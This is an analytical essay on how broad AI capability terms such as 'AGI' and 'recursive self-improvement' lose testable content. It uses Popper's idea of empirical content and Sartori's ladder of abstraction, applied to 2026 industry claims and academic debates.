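# Keeping broad AI capability terms such as "AGI" testable

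## What makes a capability term say something about the world

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system whose intelligence is as broad as a person's, unlike a program that only does one thing well, such as playing chess. Several of the largest AI companies say AGI is their goal, and governments mention it in policy documents, but no definition is generally accepted. AGI is a capability term, meaning a term for what an AI system can do. Other capability terms include "superintelligence", for AI that far exceeds people, and "recursive self-improvement", for AI that helps to build more capable AI. People use these terms when they invest, legislate and forecast, so it matters whether anyone can find out if a term applies to a given system.

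When OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, people disagreed about whether it was AGI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, disagreed in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, predicting that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the claim because, in her view, no definition or measure is stable enough to decide it.

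All of them could see the same test results. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the main ones. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the testers' standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. Walsh complained that the puzzles measure one part of intelligence, and Johnson granted that Astra may have remarkable new capabilities. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called the result meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI.

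The answers did not divide insiders from outsiders either. Seven months earlier, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had answered yes for the systems of that time in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* In March, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework under which the models of the day fell short because they trailed average people in learning from experience and in long-term memory, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* The Chinese technology outlet Huxiu reported in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) that three OpenAI executives gave three different answers within ten days: chief executive Sam Altman said the company was not quite there, research chief Mark Chen put it 80 percent of the way, and Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Some of this disagreement is factual, since anyone can check Walsh's prediction about eight-year-olds,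 but much of it would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts.

### Where the word came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper on arms races by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. Gubrud used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could run a mine, pilot an airplane or plan a battle. Hardly anyone noticed the paper. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on broadly capable AI. As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, and a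 former colleague, Shane Legg, suggested "artificial general intelligence", unaware that Gubrud had used it. Goertzel accepted the phrase with reservations. He notes that no real intelligence is completely general and that nobody has a wholly clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

At first a small research community used the term, and its members thought their field had lost sight of its original ambition. Companies then adopted it. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and put the phrase on the front page of its first business plan. OpenAI made AGI its mission in 2015, and its 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which shifted the question from minds to labor. Definitions had meanwhile been dropping physical skill. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*,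 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that as machines kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. These narrower definitions no longer covered Gubrud's example of a mine.

### Extension and intension

Philosophers distinguish a term's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its intension, the set of properties a thing must have for the term to apply. The intension of "bicycle", for example, might be a machine with two wheels in line that its rider drives by pedaling. Suppose someone rides an electric bicycle past a sign that admits only bicycles, and a walker objects. The two may agree on how powerful the motor is but disagree about whether the rider's legs must do all the work for the machine to count as a bicycle. If the town drops that requirement, the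 extension grows to include electric bicycles, and if it drops pedaling altogether, motorcycles are included too. Removing a property from the intension never shrinks the extension and usually enlarges it. The political scientist Giovanni Sartori based his "ladder of abstraction" for concepts on this trade-off.

When people were the only candidates for general intelligence, it made little practical difference which abilities a definition listed. An adult who can discuss a novel can usually also remember last week, learn a card game and make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a definition based on any of these abilities would have picked out roughly the same people.

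In AI systems, skill and generality can occur separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but, in the view of Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, general. He dates AGI to their arrival because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* contrasts this view with that of Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who holds that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. The two differ over the definition of AGI, not over how much text the models were trained on. Bach includes learning from limited data in the term's intension and Agüera y Arcas does not, so today's language models fall within Agüera y Arcas's extension but outside Bach's.

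### What a statement forbids

An intension settles which systems a term admits, but not how much information a sentence using the term carries. The philosopher of science Karl Popper proposed a measure of that information in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934). He defined the empirical content of a statement as the class of its potential falsifiers, meaning the possible observations that would show it to be false. The more a statement rules out, the more information it carries about the world. For example, "It will rain here before noon tomorrow" has empirical content because it rules out a dry morning, while "Tomorrow it will rain or it will not" has none because it rules out nothing.

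Popper's own example compares four candidate laws about closed orbits:

- *p*: all heavenly bodies move in circles.
- *q*: all planets move in circles.
- *r*: all heavenly bodies move in ellipses.
- *s*: all planets move in ellipses.

Planets are only some of the heavenly bodies, and a circle is a special case of an ellipse, so *p* implies the other three statements, and *q* and *r* each imply *s*. Four hypothetical observations show how the statements differ.

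| Observation of a closed orbit | *p* | *q* | *r* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planet on an egg-shaped path | false | false | false | false |
| A planet on an elongated ellipse | false | false | stands | stands |
| A comet on an egg-shaped path | false | stands | false | stands |
| A comet on an elongated ellipse | false | stands | stands | stands |

The law that all heavenly bodies move in circles (*p*) is the boldest, because every one of these observations would refute it. Restricting it to planets (from *p* to *q*) reduces what Popper called universality, so comets can no longer refute it. Loosening circles to ellipses (from *p* to *r*) reduces its precision, so elongated ellipses can no longer refute it. Either change removes falsifiers and therefore content. Popper compared statements by whether one class of falsifiers contains the other, because the possible observations are infinite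 and counting them would not produce a ranking. The laws *q* and *r* cannot be ranked this way, since each has falsifiers that the other lacks.

All four laws have the form "every A is B", so only an A that is not B would refute them. Widening A therefore adds possible counterexamples, while widening B removes them. "AGI" can be either A or B, so a looser definition can make some claims easier to refute and others harder.

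In "this system is AGI", the term "AGI" takes the place of B. If its definition requires physical as well as mental work, a system that cannot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, even with a robot body, is not AGI. Many people credit this test to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Once the definition drops physical work, as Mitchell describes, the same failure no longer refutes the claim. The claim becomes easier to defend because it has less content. As Popper pointed out, of two comparable statements, the one with less content is more probable on logical grounds alone.

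The forecast "any AGI will be able to run a factory without people" applies to every system the term "AGI" covers. Under a strict definition, few systems, perhaps none so far, could be counterexamples. If "AGI" covers every capable chatbot, any of them could be one, so the forecast rules out much more and is far more likely to be false.

Combining the two sentences is risky because "AGI" can change meaning between them. Suppose someone argues that this system is AGI, that any AGI can run a factory, and that this system can therefore run a factory. A listener may accept the first premise because "AGI" has a wide sense there, and the second because it has a narrow one, but then the conclusion does not follow. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman offered Huang an unusual standard for AGI, whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied, "I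 think we've achieved AGI," and added that the company would not have to stay that valuable. Later in the same conversation, Kahn notes, Huang put the odds that 100,000 of the AI agents then popular could build Nvidia at "zero percent". The two remarks are compatible under Fridman's standard. But anyone who took the headline to mean AGI in Gubrud's sense, a machine able to replace people throughout industry, would have inferred something Huang did not believe.

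Popper measures a statement's content by the observations it rules out. A statement with more content isn't necessarily true or more useful, since a self-contradiction rules out every possible observation and is useless. But a speaker who widens "AGI" to make an announcement less likely to be wrong also removes the consequences that made it interesting.

### Vague, ambiguous and empty

When a claim about AGI seems to have little content, a good way to find out why is to ask the speaker what observation would make them withdraw it. The speaker may be sure about most cases but unsure about borderline ones, may give different answers depending on which meaning they have in mind, or may have no answer. Each result indicates a different fault in the claim and needs a different fix.

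A vague term such as "tall" has both clear and borderline cases. Goertzel's book defined AGI partly by a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and an ability to solve a variety of complex problems, and Kahn asks what degree is reasonable and which problems count. The word "most" in OpenAI's charter is similarly vague. Both definitions still exclude some systems, since a pocket calculator meets neither. They need a cutoff, which can be somewhat arbitrary as long as the author states it. The DeepMind researchers set one by suggesting that an AGI must at least match the median person in all ten mental faculties on their list.

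An ambiguous term has several meanings, as "bank" does, and a more precise threshold doesn't fix that. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, while others are really asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. OpenAI has used two definitions, the charter's test of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" and the looser phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Even if both had exact thresholds, asking whether a system is AGI would still be two questions that the public hears as one. Separating the meanings and asking about each solves this, because the same person can then answer yes to one and no to the other without contradiction. A single definition can be both ambiguous and vague. Johnson points out that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses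 to reward, so the charter's wording can pick out different work in different countries even after someone has settled how much counts as "most".

A term is empty, in a particular use, when nothing could count against applying it. When reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reads the briefing as marketing. The AGI Society observes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. Used this way, "we are in the AGI era" is compatible with any benchmark score and any failure Walsh might find. The speaker has to name at least one observation that would count against the word, because this use has no unclear boundary to sharpen or multiple meanings to separate. At the same briefing, Brockman did make a testable claim, that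 Astra can work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. Anyone can test that by timing Astra on a set of forms, and the test does not depend on the word "AGI".

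## How to tell that a term has been stretched

When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, he gave no definition of AGI and did not say he was replacing the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defined AGI by the work it could do. Terms often lose their content this way as people apply them to more and more things. *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (Sartori, 1970) described the same process in political science and called it conceptual stretching, which means applying a term to more cases by blurring its defining properties instead of openly dropping some of them.

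Political scientists had begun to compare governments across the whole world. Sartori counted about 80 states in 1946 and expected about 150 before long, but the vocabulary for describing them came from centuries of Western experience. His "travelling problem" was how far a word can be applied beyond the cases it was made for and still be informative. He thought applying words more widely was necessary, because general claims about politics have to be checked against all the cases, not only the nearby ones. But he complained that most of his colleagues had taken the easy way and let their words become vaguer until they fitted everywhere.

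Terms such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement" can be stretched when applied to AI, because people first used them to describe one another, and a machine can have one part of a human ability without the rest.

### Dropping a property and blurring it

People can make a term cover more cases by dropping one of its requirements or by blurring what a requirement means. Suppose a town has a path open only to bicycles and wants to admit motorcycles. It can drop the requirement to pedal and put up a sign for two-wheelers. The new rule describes each vehicle less fully, but it is as clear as the old one, and a warden can still turn away a car. Alternatively, the town can keep the old sign while its wardens start to treat twisting a throttle as a kind of pedaling. This also lets motorcycles in, but it is no longer clear what counts as pedaling, so a warden who meets a child on a push scooter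 has no good reason to admit the scooter or to turn it away.

When someone broadens a term by openly dropping some of its defining properties, Sartori calls the result a general concept. If they blur the properties instead, he calls it a "mere generality". The properties left in a general concept stay precise, so people can still check whether a case has them.

Popper pointed out that the law "all heavenly bodies move in circles" rules out more than the same law about planets alone. Sartori doubted that wider claims have more potential falsifiers, because he saw a trade-off between how much a concept covers and how accurately it describes. The two positions are compatible as long as the other terms stay precise. If astronomers extended the law from planets to all heavenly bodies but let "circle" become vague enough to include any closed path, the wider law would not rule out any closed orbit.

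Stretching a term can also produce findings that only reflect how the word is used. One school of political scientists held that the same institution serves different purposes in different countries. Elections, for example, choose a government in one country and legitimize a despot in another. Sartori asked whether these were the same institution. If a "free election" requires that voters have alternatives, that candidates can compete and that nobody can falsify the count, then free elections serve the same purpose everywhere, which is to let voters choose and dismiss office holders. Much of the variety came from calling two different institutions "elections".

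### A ladder for AI

Concepts higher on Sartori's ladder of abstraction have fewer defining properties and cover more cases. He borrows an example from the sociologist Neil Smelser, who wanted terms for comparing very different societies. "Civil service" is useless for a society without a formal state. "Administration" covers more societies but still suggests a bureaucracy. "Staff", Max Weber's term, fits almost any political arrangement. Below all three terms, Sartori places a study of French and English state employees, which would describe what is peculiar to each country. He calls this study low-level and "staff" high-level, with a medium level in between.

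Every civil service is an administration, and every administration is a staff, so anyone who knows that a country has a civil service can say without further research that it has a staff. Going the other way, from "staff" to "administration" or "civil service", takes new information.

A ladder for AI can start from a single result, such as Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. That score depended on the harness, the software around a model that controls its memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. The table reads from the bottom up.

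| Claim about a system | Change from the claim below |
|---|---|
| It has general intelligence. | Adds a wide range of abilities |
| It has some intellectual ability. | Drops the kind of ability |
| It can learn some unfamiliar tasks. | Drops the kind of task |
| It can solve some unfamiliar puzzles. | Drops the test, the harness and the score |
| It scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the testers' standard software. | Starting point |

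It is safe to go from a score on one task to a claim of "some intellectual ability", because this only removes detail. The resulting claim is so weak that a pocket calculator satisfies it. Claiming "general intelligence" requires evidence from many other tasks, because "general" adds a requirement. Someone who infers general intelligence directly from the score has missed that requirement and treated the broad phrase as a less detailed description of the same result.

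Smelser's example uses a different word for each level, so a reader can see which level a writer means. Sartori contrasts it with "village", which the sociologist Reinhard Bendix thought misleading for India because Indian settlements lacked the cohesion the word usually implies. Scholars have to use "village" at every level. "AGI" has the same problem. Agüera y Arcas requires much less of an AGI than Gubrud did, and a reader who sees the term in a headline cannot tell how much the writer requires.

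### "It is all a matter of degree"

People who treat general intelligence as a scale, rather than argue about where it begins, still have to define what they are measuring. Mark Chen estimated that OpenAI was 80 percent of the way to AGI, but that figure means little until someone says what is at 100 percent, and OpenAI's own two definitions would put different things there. Sartori raised the same objection when colleagues hoped that asking "how much" would spare them from asking "what is". He asked, "Measurement of what?" We can rank a lake as deeper than a pond only because both have depth and we know what depth is.

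Sartori asked only that people settle what they are talking about before they attach numbers to it. He did not ask for exact measurement, and he admired the thinker who has no thermometer but can still say a good deal with "hot", "cold", "warmer" and "cooler".

Mair, in *Concepts and concept formation*, defends this rule against two critics. DeFelice objected in 1980 that if scholars may compare degrees only within one class, they cannot compare democracies with other governments. Mair answers that they can use the broader class "regime", which includes both. Jackman objected in 1985 that some concepts, such as national wealth, are purely matters of degree, so the only question is how much. Mair replies that a researcher must still define national wealth before measuring it. Mair is right, but Jackman's objection still has some force for cutoffs, because a definition of wealth does not set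 the level at which a country counts as wealthy. Similarly, even if everyone agreed on a scale of general intelligence, someone would have to choose the score at which "AGI" applies.

The political scientist David Collier describes a case from his dissertation on Lima, Peru, in which categories and degrees could both be useful. He distinguished squatter settlements, where poor people had occupied empty land and built homes, from slums, where they rented old homes. An examiner at his defense in 1970 was not satisfied with the distinction. It did become less clear over time, because settlements aged and people could renovate slums. Collier describes two remedies, both of which depend on knowing what the two original categories are. A researcher can place each neighborhood on a scale from 0 for a slum to 1 for a squatter settlement, or can add adjectives, as in "deteriorated squatter settlement".

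Collier and colleagues later recommended using "diminished subtypes", labels for cases that only partly fit a concept, to avoid stretching it. From the label "AGI without long-term memory", for example, readers can tell which property is missing, which they couldn't from "AGI" alone.

### Four questions

Sartori's account suggests four questions to ask about any capability term:

1. What properties did the term require at an earlier date, and what properties does it require now?
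2. If a property has disappeared from the list, did anyone openly drop it?
3. Which existing system fails to qualify?
4. What observation would make the speaker withdraw the label?

A term may also spread because systems have improved, without being stretched. But if an unchanged older system that did not qualify under the earlier definition would qualify today, the definition has moved. The next step is to check whether anyone acknowledged the change. Even when nobody wrote a definition down, it is useful to ask for an example of a system that does not qualify and an observation that would count against the label.

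OpenAI's use of "AGI" does badly on these questions. At the September 2026 briefing, Brockman did not keep the charter's requirements, such as autonomy, or say he was dropping them. He also named no system or test result that would count as evidence against the "AGI era".

The essay in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that AI already has human-level intelligence does much better, although its conclusion is bolder. According to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California, the four authors do not require a system to be perfect, master every field, work the way a human mind does, surpass people, act autonomously or have a body. They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

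The remaining requirements are breadth, across areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and strong performance within those areas. A chess program fails the first requirement, and a chatbot that can only make small talk about science fails the second. The paper also ranks the evidence in three levels. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next is gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The paper claims that the best models have reached the first two levels but not the third. If the olympiad results turned out to come from leaked answers, the paper would lose part of its case.

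The paper may still have dropped too many requirements. The DeepMind framework, by contrast, requires learning from experience and long-term memory, and Hawking's example doesn't help someone judge whether an AI system can run Gubrud's mine. But because the paper states openly which requirements it drops, a critic can dispute each one. "Strong performance" is still vague, but a stated cutoff would fix that.

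### Recursive self-improvement

The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has shifted more quickly. Daily AI News' *Lossy self-improvement* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, who in 2007 defined a "seed AI" as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Under this definition, the AI itself does the improving and has to understand its own workings to do so.

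In August 2026 Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, was still using the term "recursive self-improvement" in much the same way. Bao reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* that Sekhon said a model capable of true recursive self-improvement would independently redesign its whole architecture and develop new models, in a continuing loop. He said current technology was far from this. Companies could use models to help design parts of other models, but he called that a precursor and compared it to using steam engines to build the next ones. At the same event, Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI predicted recursive self-improvement for 2027 or 2028.

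By the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting it with progress the lab had already made. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described it as a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The article explains the approach as AI systems assisting scientists who design, train, debug and enhance the next systems. That explanation is the journalist's, and Kavukcuoglu may have meant something stricter, but the article's readers would have understood him in that sense.

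Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an essay skeptical of the companies' claims, gives the widest definition of recursive self-improvement, in which a system uses its own products to upgrade the thinking of its next generation. By that standard, the essay argues, human civilization has been improving itself for tens of thousands of years, because people pass on what they learn through language and books even though their brains have not grown.

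| Definition | What has to happen | Does a lab qualify if AI writes most of its code and people steer? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | An AI understands and modifies itself | No |
| Sekhon, August 2026 | A model independently redesigns its whole architecture and develops new models, in a loop | No, this is a precursor |
| The News International, November 2026 | AI helps scientists to build its successors | Yes |
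| Huxiu, December 2026 | A system uses its own products to upgrade the thinking of its next generation | Yes, and so does human civilization |

Between August and November, the definition lost its requirement of independence, so few systems could still fail to meet it. If assistance is enough, a lab whose programmers once used a simple code-completion tool also qualifies. People already disagreed about how much such assistance means. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues note that some observers took the growing use of AI in research as evidence that full automation was on the way, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. The newsletter *Newsroom Test* quotes Anthropic as writing that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". That statement makes sense only under a strict definition, because AI already helps to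 build its successors.

Kavukcuoglu's remark also seems to contradict Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which his own lab had published a month earlier. The technology news site Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and that its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

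According to the lab's figures, reported by Huxiu, AI was making 91.3 percent of code changes by September, but only 11.9 percent of merge requests (proposals to add finished code to a shared program) counted as fully autonomous. These requests involved fewer than three rounds of human instructions. In the other 88.1 percent, Huxiu reports, people set the direction, made repeated corrections or rewrote core parts. Some of these interventions may have been unnecessary, so the figures do not show how much AI could have done alone.

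Google's report and Kavukcuoglu's remark do not conflict over whether recursive self-improvement has arrived. Neither gives any evidence that it has arrived in Sekhon's sense. If the term means AI helping to build its successors, it plainly has arrived, and the figures on code are good evidence for that.

The lab's explanations for its progress are harder to reconcile, and a better definition would not help. In a Financial Times interview with Morris (2026), *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, Kavukcuoglu attributed both the recent jump in capabilities and the faster releases to self-improvement. A month earlier, the lab had credited computing power and organization for Argon. Kavukcuoglu came closer to that explanation later in the interview, when he said that the lab had not become good overnight and that investments chosen six or seven months earlier were producing results.

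Both accounts can be true if AI's help kept progress steady without speeding it up. One reason is that coding is only part of the work. Huxiu cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science according to which the parts of a process that nobody can accelerate limit the speed of the whole. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose that coding takes half of a project's time. Even if AI makes coding instantaneous, the project only doubles in speed, because a large training run still takes months. Another reason is that the research itself gets harder. Huxiu also refers to work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones and colleagues, who found that keeping up Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers. A lab in that position could depend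 heavily on AI and still see no acceleration.

To settle the matter, Google would have to estimate how fast its index would have risen without AI's help, perhaps by comparing similar teams working with and without it. If the index would have risen just as fast, AI's help was not a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, whatever it is called. If the index would have risen more slowly, Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October finding can both be true.

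### When no machine is allowed to qualify

People can also make the opposite mistake and withhold a term from every machine that succeeds. AI researchers call this the AI effect. Once a program can do something that seemed to require intelligence, such as beating a chess champion, people decide that the task never required it. If "intelligence" means whatever machines cannot yet do, then "machines are not intelligent" is true by definition and as empty as Brockman's announcement, because no achievement could count against it.

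People can change their minds about what counts as evidence of general intelligence without stretching the term. Some people expected that only a general thinker could play chess at the highest level. A program that did so and could do nothing else proved them wrong, and they could reasonably stop treating chess as evidence of general intelligence. They changed their view of what a win at chess shows while keeping the term's meaning the same.

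The Turing test is a harder case. In 1950 the computer scientist Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game", in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing did not use the term "AGI", but many people came to see the game as a test of whether a machine can think. According to Erika Johnson, researchers at the University of California San Diego found in March 2025 that people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they judged actual humans to be human.

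In a Turing test, a judge who has to choose between a person and a perfect imitation should pick each about half the time. A machine that is picked as the person well over half the time must match the judges' idea of a person better than real people do. This is a remarkable skill, but it also suggests that the test measures how well someone fits a judge's expectations, which is not the same as intelligence. Someone who once accepted the test and now rejects it for this reason has learned something about it. To avoid the AI effect, they should also say what a machine would have to do instead.

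Chen and colleagues argue that many objections to calling today's models intelligent demand more of machines than of people. One objection is that models sometimes present falsehoods as facts, but people also have false memories and biases. Critics also ask for perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any individual could offer. Chen and colleagues add that people cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, and nobody counts this against human intelligence.

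Their complaint suggests checking whether an ordinary person would meet any new requirement. A requirement to make revolutionary discoveries fails this check because it would exclude almost everyone. Requirements for long-term memory and learning from experience pass, so it would be unfair to dismiss the DeepMind framework as another case of the AI effect. Walsh's prediction about Astra only partly passes, because people can meet the standard of an eight-year-old, but Walsh didn't specify which trivial things Astra would fail to do. AI systems' abilities are so uneven that someone searching without a fixed list may find a failure in any system for years to come. If Walsh listed 20 tasks in advance and said what he would conclude if Astra completed them all, Astra's results could prove him wrong.

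## Saying what the term excludes

Someone who can't say exactly what AGI is may still be able to bound the term by saying what it isn't. Sartori set this, which is called negative identification, as the minimum for concepts meant to apply everywhere. He preferred that people stop widening a concept while it still has at least one fairly precise property that they can check in each new case, but he conceded that this is sometimes too much to ask of such broad concepts.

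Suppose a town cannot agree on who should use its path. A warden can still enforce a "no cars" sign, even though it doesn't describe the proper users, but can't enforce a sign that reads "for all users" because it excludes no one.

A term with a boundary can also turn out to apply to nothing. If "AGI" excludes any machine that an average adult can outperform at ordinary office work, someone has to test the machines, and they may all fail. If it excludes nothing, every machine qualifies without a test. Sartori called a very broad concept with a boundary an "empirical universal" and one without a boundary a "pseudo-universal". An empirical universal may still apply everywhere. Every society may have a staff in Weber's sense, for example, but a researcher can imagine a society without one and look for it.

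### When everything is a group

Sartori's example of a pseudo-universal is "group". Arthur Bentley, David Truman and Earl Latham had explained politics as the activity of groups, an idea that seemed to work in any country. Sartori complained that nobody had said what doesn't count as a group. A trade union is a group, but on a loose enough reading, so are the members of a cabinet and everyone who dislikes a tax. To refute the theory, a researcher would have to find politics without groups, and nobody had described what that would look like.

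Yet political scientists did a great deal of research under the theory's influence in the 1950s. According to Sartori, they could do so because they relied on an everyday, concrete idea of a group. Their findings about definite groups therefore had little bearing on a theory about groups of any kind. The same can happen in AI if a laboratory runs careful tests of memory or planning and publishes them as progress toward AGI, when no result would have counted against that description. Sartori allowed that a word without a boundary can still serve as a chapter heading or a filing label, and "AGI" is adequate as a label of this kind in the name of a conference.

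Sartori's discussion of political parties shows how narrowing a term can make a claim testable. He argued that parties do more than pass information from citizens to the government, because they press demands on it until it acts, and he knew of no other institution that did this. He objected to calling this function "communication" because the word covers too much. Citizens and governments communicate in some sense everywhere, even in countries without parties, so other institutions seem able to replace parties. Once merely passing on information is excluded, a critic could refute the claim that parties are irreplaceable by finding another institution that presses demands until the government acts.

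### The opposite of narrow AI

"AGI" once had such a boundary, because people used it in contrast to "narrow AI", meaning systems that do one kind of task. According to the philosophical blog post *Turing cycles*, people in the 1990s did not call algorithms such as neural networks "AI", but companies later did so for marketing, so anyone who meant something beyond ordinary machine learning needed another term.

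*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) describes the view that usually accompanies this contrast. In this view, people are the standard example of general intelligence, AGI is roughly as intelligent as people, and narrow AI is less intelligent overall, even if it excels at its few tasks. The view assumes that all intelligences can be ranked on a single scale from lower to higher. Forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" sometimes depend on the same assumption, because plotting a curve of rising intelligence requires a single scale.

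The boundary between narrow and general AI worked as long as every system was narrow. Nobody had to decide whether "general" meant doing many kinds of task or doing them as well as a person, because no machine did many kinds of task. Language models do many kinds of task, but not all of them as well as a person, so whether they count as general depends on which meaning is used.

| | Worse than a typical adult | As good as a typical adult or better |
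|---|---|---|
| One kind of task | A beginner's chess program | A pocket calculator, a strong chess engine |
| Many kinds of task | An early language model | AGI, on most definitions |

An early language model is neither narrow nor human-level, so the old contrast between AGI and narrow AI doesn't settle whether it is AGI. People who cared most about the range of tasks, such as Agüera y Arcas, could call it AGI, while people who cared about the level of performance could disagree.

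The dispute became prominent in 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), they showed that OpenAI's GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, had argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, and that developers can increase a system's skill with enough training data. In his view, a system could do well on many kinds of task without being general if it had trained on all of them.

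So "general" now has at least three opposites: limited to one task, worse than a person, and dependent on practice. When someone calls a system AGI, it helps to ask what the term is meant to rule out.

### Removing a requirement and ruling out a case

A definition can exclude a requirement, as in "AGI does not need a body", or a system, as in "a pocket calculator is not AGI", and these have opposite effects. Suppose a definition requires a system to meet *A*, *B* and *C*. Dropping *C* widens the term to include systems that meet *A* and *B* but not *C*. Excluding a particular system means that it must fail at least one requirement. If it meets all three, the author has to add another. If it already fails *A*, the list stays the same, but readers learn something about how strictly the author means *A*.

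A writer can therefore remove one requirement after another, with a good reason each time, and never rule anything out. To define a term by what it is not, the writer has to name something that does not qualify.

Chen and colleagues' essay on human-level intelligence states both what general intelligence does not require and what fails to qualify. They drop perfection, autonomy, a body and efficient learning as requirements, the last because a chess master who needed ten years to learn plays as well as one who needed a single year. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an account of the essay on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, they write that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence "despite superhuman ability at calculations". They hold that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people can recognize clear cases without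 one. This is a fair description of a vague term, and the calculator example gives the term a boundary because it shows that excellence at one thing is not enough.

The removals are harder for Chen and colleagues to defend. In a comment on the blog, Daniel Story points out that the essay starts from an informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics object that some of those tasks involve moving and handling things, Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. Story finds this puzzling because their own definition is anthropocentric. He argues that an alien who communicates only by radio might be intelligent but would lack some of the abilities the definition covers. He is right that removing the need for a body doesn't fit the definition. A better definition would be "almost all the cognitive tasks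 that a person can do through text", which would also show readers what it leaves out.

Another commenter, Will Conner, wants to restore goals as a requirement. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must carry knowledge from one area to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. Chen and colleagues concede that today's models don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave accurate answers, but only when asked. Conner finds this argument too hasty, and notes that Hawking, their example of intelligence without movement, had goals of his own. The two sides agree about what the models do but disagree about whether "AGI" should require goals. The phrase "AGI without goals of its own" would let both describe the same system correctly.

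Chen and colleagues treat one requirement differently, keeping its name but restating it as something one can test. Critics say that language models lack a model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having such a model only requires the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. A system could fail this requirement, since anyone can ask it what would happen if a bridge lost one of its supports. But Ali Hasan, another commenter, notes that the restated requirement conflicts with John Searle's "Chinese room" argument, which the essay does not discuss. Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, without understanding a word. Someone persuaded by Searle would say that the restated requirement leaves out the part that mattered, which is understanding.

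### What would change each side's verdict

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They write that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

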